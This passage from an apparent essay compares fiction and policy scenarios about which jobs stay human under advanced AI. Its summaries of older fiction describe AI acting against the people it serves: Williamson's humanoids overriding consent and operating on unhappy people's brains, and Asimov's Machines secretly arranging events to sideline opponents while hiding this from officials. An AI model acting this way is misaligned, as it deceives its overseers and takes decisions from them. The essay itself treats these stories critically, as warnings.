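In this story, companies have managed to make AI obey the law, but nobody has solved alignment in general. The ban works because the machines scrupulously join the queue. Other AI systems, rather than officials, read the transcripts that show whether someone's companion is still the same AI. The story's joke is that a country reaches a tolerable result without anyone having planned it.

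The story is right that governments often use existing law, as Pennsylvania did when it applied its medical licensing act to a chatbot. The story is weakest on foreign competition. The ban removes most of the economic benefit of AI from the United States, and it lasts because China sees the chaos and decides not to compete for several years.

### Work paid in multiples of a basic income

*Job Board 28 March 2033*, a story written as job adverts, has no such ban. In its world, AI is better than people at most work, and several adverts list salaries as multiples of universal basic income.

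One company offers 1.25 times universal basic income (UBI) for in-person therapy assistants to serve its premium customers in London, New York and Los Angeles. Applicants need fluent English and should look and act the part, but they don't need medical qualifications because an AI consultant will work alongside them. A clinic that helps people end their lives offers 1.5 times UBI to someone who will keep them company as they die. A publisher whose bestselling author is an AI pays people to write about their experiences as training data. It pays $0.004 per token, which is about three quarters of an English word, so 90,000 words, the length of a novel, would earn about $480.

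The highest-paid job on the page is picking fruit in California, at 3.5 times UBI. The advertiser boasts that people once thought electricians, plumbers and builders were irreplaceable too.

These roles stay human because customers want a person in the room or because robots can't yet do the work, not because anyone enforces them. The story satirizes this job market, but it raises a serious problem for Imas's relational sector. If a therapist's skill no longer matters and clients pay only for human company, millions of people could do her job equally well. Competition would then push her wage down towards the least that people would accept to do the job, even if people were the scarce part of the service.

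### What limits the machines in older fiction

The societies L Rudolf L describes depend mainly on legislation to reserve roles for people. Older fiction divides the work in several other ways. Examples include Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), Isaac Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) and Iain M. Banks's Culture series, which began in 1987.

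| Work | What limits the machines | Roles people keep | Who enforces the limit | Author's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With Folded Hands* | Nothing | None | Nobody | Horror |
| *Player Piano* | Custom | Manager, engineer, a few trades | An elite with degrees | Bitter |
| *Dune* | Religion | All work that needs thought | Religious and political authorities | Mixed |
| *The Evitable Conflict* | Their own restraint | Official and manager, largely in name | The machines | Left open |
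| The Culture novels | Their own restraint | Anything people enjoy | The machines | Approving |

Williamson's humanoids serve people and guard them from harm. They take over work, then driving and cooking, because people might hurt themselves. If anyone stays unhappy, the humanoids operate on that person's brain. At the end, the main character, who used to sell robots, sits with nothing to do and insists that he is happy.

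An aligned AI wouldn't behave like this, because it would stop when people told it to. The story is more useful as a warning about safety rules that override consent. If AI surgeons killed far fewer patients than human ones, a government might ban human surgeons for the patients' own good. Legislators already use this argument to keep unlicensed people out of medicine.

In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, engineers record the movements of a skilled machinist and use the recording to run the machines that replace him and his colleagues. People who don't test well enough to become managers or engineers must join the army or a public works corps. They have comfortable homes and steady incomes, but they know that nobody needs what they do. They call the corps the "Reeks and Wrecks". Credentials matter so much that even the estate agent has a doctorate. Vonnegut had worked in public relations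 at General Electric, where he saw a machine tool that ran without a skilled operator.

Vonnegut's elite can lose their jobs to machines too. One engineer invents a device that does his job, and the company dismisses him. After a rebellion, the people who smashed the machines start repairing them, because they enjoy being useful again. Vonnegut sympathises with the rebels but doesn't seem to think they could have won.

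He did expect educated people to keep their work longest. *Work in the Future* (2026), a feature in a journal of science fiction research, describes the opposite worry today, that AI will take work from lawyers, accountants, doctors, scientists and even artists.

*Dune* takes place thousands of years after a holy war against computers. Scripture forbids machines that imitate the human mind, so rulers employ "mentats", people trained from childhood to calculate and analyse. A priestess explains that people once handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this let other people who owned machines enslave them. Her explanation resembles the argument for keeping soldiers and officials human.

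Yet the ban doesn't free anyone in *Dune*. A few noble families own whole planets, and one guild controls all interstellar travel because only its navigators can guide the ships. Keeping a role human does little to spread power if very few humans can hold it. In Herbert's later books, engineers sell devices that come close to breaking the ban, and navigation machines eventually end the guild's monopoly. Religious refusal lasts a remarkably long time, but people can always gain something by evading it.

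In *The Evitable Conflict*, computers called the Machines advise the officials who run the world economy. When small things go wrong, such as a delayed canal and a surplus of steel, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are causing them on purpose, to move a few of their opponents out of influential posts with as little harm as possible. The officials still hold office, but they no longer decide anything important. The Machines conceal this because the truth would hurt people's pride. The head of the world government finds the idea horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful because there will be no more wars.

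In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, people know that superintelligent "Minds" run everything, and they mostly don't care. Nobody needs to work. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), a visitor to a Culture ship meets a man wiping tables, although the ship could easily do it. He usually studies alien religions, but he wipes tables because he enjoys it and other people like a clean table. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer asks a Mind whether it could write music as good as his. The Mind says it could, but points out that people still climb mountains though others can fly to the top.

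The man wiping tables keeps a role without a subsidy, a law or a customer who insists on a human. He fits Korinek and Juelfs's suggestion that people who enjoy a job could go on doing it for its own sake. But he has no power over the Minds. They leave people alone partly because of their own customs, and they shun a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission. This is enough to protect people because Banks makes the Minds so decent. Someone who doubts that real AI companies or governments would be as decent won't find the Culture reassuring.

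### Scenarios for policymakers

Organisations that advise governments and companies tend to look less far ahead. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) describes four versions of 2030, based on whether AI progress is faster or slower and whether the workforce is better or worse prepared. It calls them Supercharged Progress, the Age of Displacement, the Co-Pilot Economy and Stalled Progress.

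In Stalled Progress, AI improves steadily but workers lack important skills, so companies automate jobs they can't fill. Machines mostly replace people in routine roles, while skilled trades and manual work become more valuable. These roles stay human because machines can't yet do them cheaply enough, not because of any law or moral belief. The Forum treats the result as a disappointment, with slow growth and a widening gap between places with AI expertise and those without.

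In a separate World Economic Forum (2026) article, Dante Disparte, strategy chief of the financial company Circle, predicts that customers in 2030 will find AI service indistinguishable from human service, particularly in finance. This would make frontline service jobs harder to find for people starting out, while leaders would stay accountable for results. Like L Rudolf L, he expects people at the top to keep their posts while newcomers struggle to get in. Customers who can't tell the two kinds of service apart can choose a person only if someone tells them which is which. In Rubin and colleagues' experiments, labelling a message as human or AI was enough to change how people felt about it. Disclosure rules could therefore determine how many of these jobs survive.

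The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups in EU policymaking, imagines a happier 2035, in which people trust AI and most have a personal AI assistant (EESC, 2024). Workers help design the systems at their workplaces and audit them regularly, under a principle of "human in control". Many people earn a living in ways that hardly anyone could have imagined ten years earlier. Employers and unions keep people involved by negotiating with each other, an approach the committee strongly supports.

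The committee's scenario closely resembles *A History of the Future*, which also has Europeans formally in charge of AI. The difference is whether their involvement changes anything. A worker who audits a system every month but can't have it withdrawn is in the same position as the office workers in L Rudolf L's scenario. The committee's scenario assumes that audits work but doesn't explain how workers would keep up with systems that became far more capable than they were.

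*News Archive 2025-2075*, published by the Association of Professional Futurists, is a set of invented news items. In one, dated October 2030, official statisticians project that the number of software developers in the United States will shrink by 1%. An engineer who has lost her job says the industry still hires only people who install chips in data centres. The author then asks readers how they would feel and what kind of life they might lead, and warns that the collection isn't a rigorous scenario exercise and leaves out many important forces.

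In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a US organisation concerned with risks from AI, held a contest for descriptions of the world in 2045. Entrants wrote a timeline and two short stories about a day in somebody's life. They had to assume that artificial general intelligence had existed for at least five years, that there had been no global catastrophe, and that the future looked bright. They could decide which roles stayed human. The entries may be a useful record of what people hope for, but because the rules required optimism, the number of optimistic entries is not evidence of how likely a good future is.

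Fuqua, in *Dateline*, describes a February 2026 scenario by Citrini, an investment research firm, that ends in economic collapse. The scenario takes the form of a memo from June 2028. AI replaces office workers, who then spend less. Companies automate more to protect their profits, so more people lose their incomes, until borrowers can't pay their mortgages. The collapse happens even though the AI does what employers want, because neither buyers nor the law reserves enough office jobs for humans.

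Fuqua says the story felt coherent and almost inevitable to readers, but a loop like this can also fade out. Suppose that companies cut 100 in wages, that workers then spend 80 less, and that companies respond to each lost dollar of sales by cutting another 50 cents in wages. The second round of cuts is 40, the third is 16, and so on. In general, if $c$ is the share of lost wages that becomes lost sales, and $s$ is the wages that companies cut for each dollar of lost sales, then an initial cut of $W$ leads to a total of

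$$\frac{W}{1 - cs}$$

as long as $cs$ is less than 1. Here $cs$ is 0.4 and the total is about 167, which would be painful but wouldn't keep growing. If companies cut $1.25 or more in wages for each dollar of lost sales, the cuts would never shrink. The calculation leaves out falling prices, government help and spending by the owners of AI, any of which could weaken the loop. A story can list the links in such a chain correctly and still be wrong about the outcome, because the outcome depends on how strong each link is.

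### What the stories and reports leave out

The stories pay much more attention to status and boredom than the policy scenarios do. Joe Smith wants to be a businessman more than he wants to be useful. The office worker feels guilty although she is well paid, and Vonnegut's public workers mock their own jobs. The Forum can count people with jobs in 2030, but its count would not distinguish a nurse from a professional rubber-stamper. This matters for job mandates because people who find their jobs humiliating may get little from them besides pay.

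The reports deal with the transition better than the fiction does, covering who can retrain, which regions fall behind, and what employers should do next year. Williamson's humanoids take over a town almost overnight, and Banks begins his stories long after anyone in the Culture had to earn a living. The reports also include changes that are too undramatic for most novels but might affect millions of people, such as a bookkeeper retiring at 58, two years early, because of AI.

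Each genre is also prone to its own bias. Fiction needs conflict, and contented people don't provide much of it. Banks mostly wrote about the Culture's spies, mercenaries and diplomats, who work at its edges among less fortunate societies. Fiction is therefore likely to exaggerate how miserable people would be without necessary work. Policy reports need something to recommend. A scenario in which no amount of training helped anyone compete with AI would not help a company much in planning its training budget, which may be one reason so few reports describe the world that L Rudolf L starts from.
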